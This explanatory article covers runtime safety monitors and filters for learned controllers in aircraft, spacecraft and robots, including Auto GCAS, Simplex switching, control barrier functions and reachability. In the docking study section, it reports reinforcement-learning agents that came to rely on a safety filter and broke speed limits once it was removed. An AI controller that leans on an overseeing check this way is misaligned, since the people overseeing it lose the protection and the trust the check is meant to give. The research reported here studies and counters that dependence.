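Boeing also had a small test aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing to try their tools on it during the programme's 18-month first phase. As the aircraft taxied, the tools detected an obstacle and steered round it. They also detected when somebody had obscured the camera's view or added noise to it, and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

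These tests show that the tools can run on a real aircraft and trigger a sensible response. They are weak evidence of the tools' reliability, because DARPA, which paid for the work, did not say how many trials there were, how many failed or how often the aircraft stopped unnecessarily. DARPA's programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work remained before real-world deployment, including better coverage of hazards and robustness to changing surroundings.

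Collins Aerospace built its part of the first-phase demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system and gave the learned component a simulated defect. Monitors detected the resulting danger and intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The design uses several monitors built from conventional algorithms, meant to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it unnecessarily. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the company's slide deck, raises the question of whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network itself. A monitor that checks the aircraft's position on the runway, for instance, needs another reliable way to measure that position.

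*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a paper by Darren Cofer of Collins and colleagues on a flight test of a different neural network, used for collision avoidance with runtime assurance. In slides on a verification of Boeing's collision-avoidance network, Cofer (2023) reports that it always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but not from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. That network's inputs describe the encounter directly, so the result is not evidence about networks that use camera images.

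### Specifications for perception

Recent work often starts from a perception contract, a limit on the network's errors strict enough to prove the whole control loop safe. For example, if the loop is safe whenever the estimated position is within half a metre of the true one, engineers need evidence that the network stays within that limit in operation, but they no longer need to define what counts as a realistic image. A change in conditions can undermine that evidence.

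Peper, Miao and colleagues address that change in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). They give each error rate a range instead of a single value and calculate the highest probability of failure within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the error rates there fall within the old ranges. If the ranges allow TaxiNet to misjudge a straight heading 25 to 35 per cent of the time, and data from a new airport suggest a rate of 50 per cent, the old guarantee probably doesn't apply there. They tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car, but not on an aircraft.

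The ranges must be wide enough to hold for every state at once. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) divides the permitted chance of error equally among the states. To be 95 per cent confident that the ranges hold for 100 states at once, engineers need 99.95 per cent confidence in each, which requires wider ranges or more data.

Contracts can also correct perception during operation. The method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) finds all the states the contract allows for a given estimate and makes the controller act on the riskiest one. If the warehouse robot's estimated gap is 3 metres and the contract allows an error of half a metre, the robot acts as if the gap were 2.5 metres. The proof requires that any action safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This condition is easier to meet when the only danger is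 ahead than on a taxiway, where steering away from one edge means steering towards the other. The correction also fails if the network's error exceeds what the contract allows.

Landing by camera raises the same problems at higher speed. Many systems find keypoints, such as the runway's corners, and use geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from them. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) specifies the permitted errors for all the keypoints jointly. This makes sense because the effect on the estimated position depends on how the errors combine. For example, shifting all four corners in the same direction affects the estimate differently from spreading them apart.

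*LARD 2.0* (2026), which supplies data sets for vision-based landing, describes research systems that estimate their own uncertainty and monitor it during the approach. It concludes that landing by vision alone is technically feasible. But it finds that most of the work relies on private data or a single simulator, and rarely details the conditions the data cover. Without those details, nobody else can judge whether a measured error rate applies to another runway.

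## Auto GCAS: an automatic system that takes over before a crash

Nobody has verified that a network like TaxiNet steers safely in all conditions. Engineers can instead let an unverified controller run and have a second system override it when danger is close. The US Air Force has done this on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS uses no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, but it is a fairly simple example of one controller supervising another.

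### Crashes in undamaged aircraft

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. They can happen when a pilot loses track of which way is up, concentrates too hard on a target, or passes out in a tight turn.

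*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic cockpit voice warned him to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio three times, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

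### When the system takes over

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately, using the aircraft's position and motion from its navigation equipment and the terrain height from an onboard database. It takes over when that path, with a safety buffer, touches the terrain.

The trigger therefore depends on the escape route, not the aircraft's present course. A pilot attacking a ground target may be on course to hit the ground for many seconds and still be able to escape easily, so a system that reacted only to the course would interrupt every such attack.

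Auto GCAS always recovers the aircraft the same way, by rolling until the wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system prompts the pilot to act before it takes over. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, and the system returns control as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

A simplified dive shows how late the recovery can begin. Suppose an aircraft dives towards flat ground at speed $V$ and angle $\gamma$. It needs a time $t$ to roll upright and build up to a pull of $n$ times gravity, and it continues along the same line meanwhile. It then follows a circular arc until it is level. Gravity cancels up to 1 g of the pull, so at least $(n-1)g$ is left to bend the path, which gives the arc a radius of at most $V^2/(n-1)g$. The height needed is

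$$h = Vt\sin\gamma + \frac{V^2}{(n-1)g}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

An aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 200 m/s (about 390 knots) descends at 141 m/s. If it takes 2 seconds to roll and build up the pull, it loses 283 metres before the arc begins. With $n = 5$ and $g$ rounded to 10 m/s², it loses another 293 metres in the arc, so it needs 576 metres to recover. From 2,000 metres, it must start recovering within about 10 seconds. If it starts half a second later than that, it is 71 metres too low and hits the ground while still descending at about 74 m/s.

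The distance depends heavily on the dive angle and the delay. A 60-degree dive needs 846 metres, and one more second of delay in the 45-degree dive raises the distance to 717 metres. The calculation leaves out any speed gained during the dive, which would make the true distance longer.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order of priority:

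1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. Do not interfere. It must let the pilot fly low, fight and use weapons, and act only when necessary.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is Auto GCAS's lowest priority, because an automatic recovery can itself cause harm. If a navigation unit failed, for example, a recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. It also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Each exclusion prevents one kind of harm but leaves the pilot unprotected in that situation.

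The second requirement conflicts with the third over timing. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The designers used the results to define a nuisance by how many seconds remained before the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. An automatic recovery with fewer than 1.5 seconds remaining was not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

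In the example dive, the aircraft loses 212 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, so an acceptable recovery begins between 576 and 788 metres above the ground. A 100-metre buffer for errors in the terrain data fits easily within that range. But in a shallow 10-degree dive at the same speed, the aircraft descends at only 35 m/s, and the same buffer would trigger the recovery nearly 3 seconds early. Larger buffers therefore cause more nuisance recoveries during low flying. Pilots can reduce these by switching from the normal mode to one with minimal buffers and less protection.

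Pilots can also turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off, and they say that the order of the requirements was critical to the system's acceptance. A system that triggers too early might save fewer lives than one that triggers slightly later and that pilots leave on. Early triggering is still a research problem, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that it disrupts pilots' work and weakens their trust.

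### Tests, fielding and saves

The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data that later proved unusable. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data left out flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident rates. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

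According to Shapiro, testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 550. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours, or 11 an hour, so the testers must have provoked them deliberately. The tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but weaker evidence of how often the system would interrupt ordinary flying.

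The Air Force began retrofitting F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the system saved two pilots within four months. Edwards AFB, where much of the testing took place, dates the first installations to 2013. About two-thirds of F-16s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and every active F-22 have the system, according to Air Force Safety Center figures in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reports in *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

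Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents; an F-16 can carry two people. The company's head in Israel gave the same numbers as minimums in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. Totals for F-16s also leave out saves in other aircraft, such as one in an F-22 in June 2020 that Popular Science reports.

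The published totals come without a rule for what counts as a save. Somebody has to judge from the data recorded at each activation whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In the Arizona case, the instructor did not know at first whether the student had woken up in time. He and others worked out what had happened from a recording of the cockpit display. It seems safe to call this case a save, since Shapiro puts the student less than four seconds from death. But Lockheed Martin notes that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself, so less extreme cases could be hard to classify.

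The number of saves alone also doesn't show how effective the system is. Measuring that would require accident rates per flying hour with and without it, the same kind of information that Mapes found missing in 2003. The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, but the number of saves can't confirm that, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The saves do exceed one Air Force forecast, made in 2016, of 10 lives saved over the F-16's remaining service.

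Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs with Auto GCAS by 2028. Lawmakers have pressed for faster installation since an F-16V crashed in January 2026, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). The air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have helped, because it depends on the aircraft's computers and does not act after certain failures.

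### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed. A Simplex system is a safety filter that switches fully from an unverified main controller to a simpler backup. In an F-16, the main controller is the pilot and the backup is the roll and pull-up.

The switch must act while the backup can still succeed. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the permitted states, and let $\mathcal{C}_b$ be a smaller set in which the backup can keep the system indefinitely. For a robot, $\mathcal{C}_b$ could be the states in which it stands still, clear of obstacles. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so engineers may use a safe circling path instead. Let $\varphi_b(t; x')$ be the state after the backup has run for time $t$ from state $x'$. The main controller may stay in charge only if

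$$\varphi_b(t; x') \in \mathcal{C}\ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T, \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_b(T; x') \in \mathcal{C}_b$$

for every state $x'$ that the system could enter before the backup takes effect. That period includes the wait until the next check and any delay in switching. When a check fails, the backup takes over, and it can still succeed because the previous check covered the time that has passed. The warehouse robot's distance test has the same form, with full braking as the backup.

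Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, as with the robot's formula, or simulate the backup's path during operation, as Auto GCAS does. Simulation works better for varied terrain and complicated motion, but its errors grow as the predicted path gets longer.

The switch also needs a rule for when to return control. If it returns control as soon as the test passes, it may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

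The backup does not need to be verified if the system checks each of its plans before relying on it. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), the backup proposes a sequence of commands, and the main controller keeps control only while a checked sequence is available. If the next proposal fails the check, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. The researchers applied this to simulated F-16s, using a collision avoidance controller based on ACAS Xu that they knew could give unsafe advice.

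Backups can conflict with each other. For example, a climb away from the ground might take an aircraft into restricted airspace. One solution is to deal with the most urgent danger first and accept that the aircraft may enter the restricted airspace. Another is a combined system that looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues say that this greatly increases cost and development time.

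### Can it make any learned controller safe?

Hobbs and colleagues say that a verified system of this kind guarantees safety whatever the main controller does. This is useful for machine learning, because developers can retrain a network without verifying the switch and backup again. The claim is mathematically sound if the system measures its own state accurately, the backup works from that state, and the permitted set excludes everything harmful. Auto GCAS meets these conditions unusually well because its navigation equipment and terrain database work even when the pilot is unconscious, the ground does not move, and the sky above is usually empty.

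Flight tests on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test advanced flight software, give some direct evidence. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a safety filter over five flights in September 2024. The filter gradually blends the main controller's commands with those of a backup controller, which makes a level 180-degree turn, instead of switching abruptly between them. An AI pilot can fly the X-62A, but in these tests a human flew it and deliberately tried to break the limits on altitude, position and g-force.

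The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits throughout the reported tests. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the filter's simplified model did not fully capture how the aircraft responds to commands. It also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary, who runs a company that develops this kind of technology, and his colleagues count all 14 test points as successes.

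A hostile human pilot is a demanding test, but a learned agent might give faster or stranger commands. The tests also had good navigation data, fixed boundaries and plenty of room to turn. They are therefore much better evidence about whether a filter can restrain an aggressive controller than about how it behaves when it lacks accurate information about where the danger is.

Cars often lack a state estimate that is independent of the main controller. If the same learned perception system feeds both the planner and the switch, both fail when it misses a pedestrian. In Tempe, an emergency brake that relied on Uber's perception system would have reacted too late. The Volvo's factory braking system, which had its own radar but was disabled, could have served as an independent backup.

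A safe fallback is also harder to find on a road. Braking hard can cause a collision from behind, and a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over, which was its fallback. Switching to a fallback cannot solve this problem, because the right action depends on surroundings that the software may have misunderstood.

Even with accurate information, a switch enforces only the limits engineers have given it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty route commands, such as commands that skipped a checkpoint or entered a restricted area. A Simplex system designed to prevent collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the cars completed their missions 44 per cent of the time, the same as with no protection. A monitor that also predicted whether each command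 would break the mission's rules raised the success rate to 73 per cent and reduced violations of restricted areas from 31 to 15 per cent. The monitor's fallback was to slow down and stay in lane, which prevents many collisions but cannot always return a car to a route it has already left.

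## Spacecraft docking: training a controller behind a safety filter

Auto GCAS restrains a pilot who already knows how to fly. Engineers can also use a safety filter while a neural network is still learning to control a vehicle, so that its early mistakes do no damage. The danger is that the network learns to rely on the filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, mostly using a simulated spacecraft docking task.

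### The docking task

A 12 kg spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target. It docks if it comes within 20 metres of the target at less than 0.2 m/s, and arriving any faster counts as a crash. The run also fails if the spacecraft strays more than 200 metres away or takes too long.

As the spacecraft approaches, its speed must not exceed 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each remaining metre. The limit is 0.5 m/s at 150 metres, 0.4 at 100 and 0.24 at 20. A spacecraft travelling exactly at the limit would still arrive slightly too fast, so the network has to learn the last part of the slowdown itself.

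In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward. Here the reward rises as the spacecraft gets closer to its docking target and when it docks, and falls when it crashes, strays or runs out of time.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a limit on the state, such as a maximum speed, into a limit on the controls. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For a spacecraft approaching in a straight line, at distance $r$ and closing speed $v$, a suitable function is the margin below the speed limit:

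$$h = 0.2 + 0.002r - v$$

The filter allows only those actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. *HULK* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, gives the exact bound: $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ per second, the margin takes at least 7 seconds to halve.

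Let $u$ be the spacecraft's acceleration towards the target. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed grows at rate $u$, so $dh/dt = -0.002v - u$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le 0.1h - 0.002v$$

At 100 metres, this gives the following limits.

| Closing speed | Margin $h$ | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.2 | 0.0196 m/s² |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.1 | 0.0094 m/s² |
| 0.4 m/s | 0 | −0.0008 m/s² (must brake) |
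| 0.45 m/s | −0.05 | −0.0059 m/s² (must brake harder) |

The last row shows that the rule also brings a speeding spacecraft back towards the limit.

The filter then picks the allowed action closest to the one the network proposed:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u\, (u - u_{\text{learned}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

At 0.3 m/s, the filter leaves a proposed acceleration of 0.005 m/s² unchanged but reduces one of 0.05 m/s² to 0.0094 m/s². The value of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter acts. With $\alpha = 1$, the cap at 0.3 m/s would be 0.0994 m/s², so the filter would rarely interfere until the spacecraft was close to the limit. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the cap would be 0.0004 m/s², and the approach would be very slow.

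In two or three dimensions, the filter changes only the part of the motion that reduces the margin too fast. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from a pillar and $\alpha = 0.5$, so it may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the network's output is 1 m/s towards the pillar and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter halves the approach speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula for this correction, which is much faster than solving an optimisation problem at every training step.

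### When the thrusters are too weak

The guarantee holds only if the spacecraft can always brake as hard as the condition requires. Hamilton and colleagues limit the thrust in each direction to 1, apparently in newtons, so a 12 kg spacecraft can brake at up to 0.083 m/s². That is about a hundred times the braking needed at 0.4 m/s in the table.

Suppose a fault leaves only 0.0005 m/s² of braking. At 100 metres and 0.4 m/s, no available action satisfies the condition, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Even with full braking, the spacecraft reaches the 20-metre line at 0.28 m/s and crashes. Arriving at 0.2 m/s would have required a speed of no more than 0.35 m/s at 100 metres. Engineers therefore have to build the braking limit into the safe set, as they did with the warehouse robot's stopping distance. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments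 Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) warns of the same problem in drones. Software can relax the condition when it has no solution, so that the robot still receives a command, but safety is then no longer guaranteed.

Outside forces also reduce the thrust available for braking. The straight-line example ignores orbital motion, which can add about 0.0003 m/s² of acceleration at 100 metres. Hamilton and colleagues include this motion in their simulation. In *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, Breeden and Panagou (2021) guarantee safety against any disturbance up to a stated size by always assuming the worst one. As a result, the spacecraft can use only part of its safe set when conditions are calm.

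The docking function is convenient because it includes speed, which the thrusters change directly. If a function depends only on position, such as the distance to a tree, its rate of change depends on speed but not on acceleration, so the condition would put no limit on the controls. Engineers solve this by differentiating repeatedly until the controls appear, and call the result a high-order barrier function. A drone controlled through its rotors' torque can need four differentiations, because torque changes the rate of tilting, which changes the tilt and therefore the acceleration, which changes the speed and then the position.

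### What 880 agents learned

Hamilton and colleagues compared four filters in an ablation study, which removes or changes one part of a system at a time to see what each part contributes. Two of the filters switch to a backup controller, as Auto GCAS does, and two make the smallest correction that satisfies barrier conditions. One filter of each kind uses a formula for the safe set, and the other simulates the path the spacecraft would take under the backup controller.

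The researchers combined these filters with different kinds of training, two learning algorithms and three tasks (balancing a pendulum, docking in two dimensions and docking in three), for a total of 88 set-ups. Because reinforcement learning results depend heavily on chance, they trained ten agents in each set-up. They then tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

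The table gives averages for two-dimensional docking with the learning algorithm PPO and the formula-based filters. For agents trained without a filter, the "filter on" column shows results with the correcting filter.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Time over the speed limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 61% | 37% | 126 of 288 s |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 68% | 69% | 1 of 771 s |
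| Correcting filter | 96% | 23% | 127 of 137 s |
| Correcting filter, penalty when it intervenes | 93% | 80% | 153 of 391 s |
| Switching filter | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 s |
| Switching filter, penalty when it intervenes | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 s |

The agents trained behind the correcting filter without a penalty came to depend on it. They had the best docking rate in the table with the filter on but the worst with it off, when they also broke the speed limit more than 90% of the time. They had little reason to learn to slow down, since the filter always did it for them. Unsafe habits can also go unnoticed if docking rate is the only measure. The agents trained behind the switching filter without a penalty docked almost as often with it off as with it on, but with it off they were speeding two-thirds of the time.

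Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, partly by chance, and that penalising them for triggering it makes this less likely. On the pendulum task, most agents did equally well without the filter. Recording the filter's action in the training data in place of the network's own was meant to reduce dependence, but PPO agents trained this way docked in at most 3 per cent of runs. Agents trained with the other algorithm, SAC, rarely docked with any filter, probably because the rewards suited PPO, so the docking results are weak evidence about SAC.

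The researchers advise using penalties without a filter if mistakes in training are harmless, and using both if mistakes could cause harm. They also rank the formula-based switching filter as the best for training, perhaps because it lets the agent explore freely until the last moment.

The ranking of the filters is less certain than the advice. The researchers appear to have trained new agents without filters for each comparison. Those with a speeding penalty docked unaided in 68, 69, 76 and 93 per cent of two-dimensional runs, although their training should have been the same each time. Gaps of 10 or 20 percentage points between filters may therefore be due to chance, but the differences in speeding are much too large for chance to explain.

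The filters also had flaws. Agents trained behind the switching filter without a speeding penalty averaged −22.5 points with it on. An agent loses at least 0.1 points for each second over the speed limit, and the rest of a good run earns about 2, so these agents must have spent much of each run over the limit, though probably by only a small margin. In three-dimensional docking, the correcting filter that simulated its backup intervened at every step. Agents trained with a speeding penalty but no filter docked in 80 per cent of runs on their own, but in 3 per cent with this filter on.

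All of this happened in simulation with perfect measurements, but it is still better evidence than many earlier comparisons. When Hamilton and colleagues reran published studies with the original code, they found that some had made the task easier for the safe methods, for example by giving them easier starting positions. After they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

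Yang and colleagues found the same dependence in another task, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Agents trained behind a barrier filter succeeded in 98.8 per cent of 1,000 test environments with the filter on and 38.7 per cent with it off. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a safety penalty succeeded in 51.4 per cent. Agents trained with both succeeded in 99 per cent with the filter on and 92.7 per cent with it off. Training with the penalty alone gave 91.9 per cent, so it accounted for most of the improvement in unaided behaviour. The filter helped more when the robot's motion was randomly disturbed, with success rates of 91.7 per cent for both and 87.6 per cent for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training.

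*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that controllers trained without a filter and its penalty needed to issue commands 1.3 to 1.8 times as often as those trained with both. It removed the two together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. *HULK* points out that a network does not inherit the filter's guarantee, so even when one behaves well without the filter, the only evidence for its safety is test results.

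### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A barrier function written by hand may require more braking than the thrusters can supply, or exclude safe states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe.

It starts from the present margin $\ell(x)$, such as the gap to an obstacle, and calculates the smallest margin that the system will meet if it acts as well as possible from now on:

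$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controls}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(x(t))$$

The safe set contains every state where $V$ is at least zero. The warehouse robot's best action is full braking, so its value is $V = d - v^2/2b$. In the earlier example, where the robot is 0.6 metres from the box and can no longer stop in time, $\ell$ is 0.6 but $V$ is −0.4.

Few systems have such a simple formula. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation that a computer solves instead, one time step at a time:

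$$V(x) = \min\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V(x_{\text{next}})\big\}$$

A state's value is its present margin or the value of the best state reachable from it, whichever is lower. The computer applies this rule to a grid of states until the values stop changing. This calculation looks for the best action at every state, whereas the backward search for ACAS Xu followed the advice of fixed networks.

The amount of computation depends on the number of quantities in the state. With 100 grid points for each quantity, docking along a line (distance and speed) needs 10,000 points. Docking in three dimensions has six quantities and needs a trillion points, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. A walking robot with 36 quantities would need $10^{72}$ points. Checking a barrier condition at the present state takes far less computation, provided someone has already found a valid function.

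A controller that follows $V$ strictly never lets the margin shrink, according to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), so engineers usually switch it on only near the boundary. A barrier function lets the margin shrink while it is large, and so does a newer combination of the two methods, the control barrier value function.

Researchers avoid the grid by training a neural network to approximate $V$. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to do this for a robot hand, then builds a switching filter and a smoother correcting filter from the result. But the exact solution's guarantee does not carry over to the approximation. If the true value is −0.4 and the network overestimates it by 0.5, the network outputs 0.1, so the filter treats a doomed state as safe and doesn't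 intervene. A small average error doesn't rule this out, because one wrong sign near the boundary is enough.

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that the problem gets worse when one network has to cover many arrangements of obstacles, because its errors may occur only in rare ones. The exact method, however, requires solving the equation again whenever an obstacle moves. Their network uses only nearby obstacles as input, and they train it to underestimate the safe set and then enlarge that estimate, while searching for counterexamples. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) proposes conditions that would prove a learned filter safe if a verifier confirmed them.

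### Results on real robots

Barrier filters now run fast enough for small flying robots. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes three drone flights among nine obstacles. The onboard computer ran the filter 250 times a second and steered the drone around anything in its path. External cameras measured the drone's position, so the flights did not test the filter with the drone's own sensors. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies a filter to a 100 kg humanoid with 33 joints that a person controls remotely.

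On real machines, $h$ does not always stay above zero as the theory guarantees. In one of three runs in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026), it fell below zero as a drone came within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. The barrier function included a safety margin of 0.35 metres, so the drone, whose radius was 0.22 metres, still missed the obstacle by about 3 centimetres. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports similar dips on a delivery robot avoiding pedestrians and attributes them to measurement noise and an imperfect model. Spare distance prevented a collision in both cases.

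Extra distance may not be enough when an obstacle doesn't move as modelled. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone. The training model had the drone flying straight at constant speed, but the real drone turned towards the robot at random. After one such turn, a robot with a Hamilton–Jacobi filter collided with the drone, while one with the paper's filter, designed for uncertain motion, avoided it.

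A filter that only prevents harm can also stop a robot from doing its job. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested filters on a four-legged robot that had to jump a gap. In 1,000 simulated attempts, a filter that only avoided falls rarely let the robot across. One that also aimed for the far side often got it there, but the robot could fall after landing. The successful filter also required the robot to stay safe after landing, and it worked on a real robot too. Yang and colleagues trained a network with a filter and a penalty, then ran it on a real humanoid without the filter. The robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high, on which a network trained without either stumbled.

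Most of the evidence for spacecraft still comes from simulation. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (2026), Meinert, Stadler and colleagues turned European Space Agency guidelines into filters for approaching and grasping a tumbling object, and tested them in a simulator. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to trace the paths of simulated spacecraft. Such tests show how a controller behaves in real time, but air resistance and delays keep drones from following those paths exactly, according to *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026).

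A learned controller has docked a real robot in orbit, though with a simpler safeguard than a barrier filter. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, describe a test on 27 May 2025 with Astrobee, a 30-centimetre cube that uses electric fans to move around inside the International Space Station. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, trained the controller's small network in 10,000 parallel simulations. Starting with easy manoeuvres and gradually adding variation raised its success rate in simulation from about 10 to 92 per cent.

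The first docking attempt failed when the robot's position error passed a preset threshold. The software switched to NASA's standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure, but suspect that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. The switch worked the one time it was needed, but nobody had proved that it would always act early enough to prevent a collision. The researchers leave verifiable safety guarantees to future work.

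## A drone that checks unusual scenes with a language model

Astrobee's software abandoned its first docking attempt because the position error passed a preset threshold. But some dangers don't appear in any number that a robot tracks. Suppose a delivery drone is about to land on a burning roof. The camera works, the position estimate is accurate, the software correctly identifies the roof, and the controller could make a perfect landing. The drone still shouldn't land there, but nobody has given it a rule about burning roofs.

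Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, call this a semantic failure, because the danger comes from what the scene means for the robot's task. Engineers could train a classifier to spot fires, but there would always be another case they had not thought of. Participants at the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* listed responding to such unforeseen events among the main challenges in designing control systems. Sinha and colleagues propose AESOP, a system that consults a language model when a scene looks unlike anything in the drone's records.

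### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs and failing tasks

Runtime monitors for learned systems look for different kinds of trouble, which do not always occur together.

| What the monitor looks for | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | A keyboard is lying near the landing pad | The drone may be able to land anyway |
| Wrong output | An object detector reports a stop sign, but the camera sees a picture of one on a billboard | The robot has no correct answer to compare with |
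| Failing task | A robot arm misses an object, then carries on as if it had picked it up | The failure may become obvious only after the damage |

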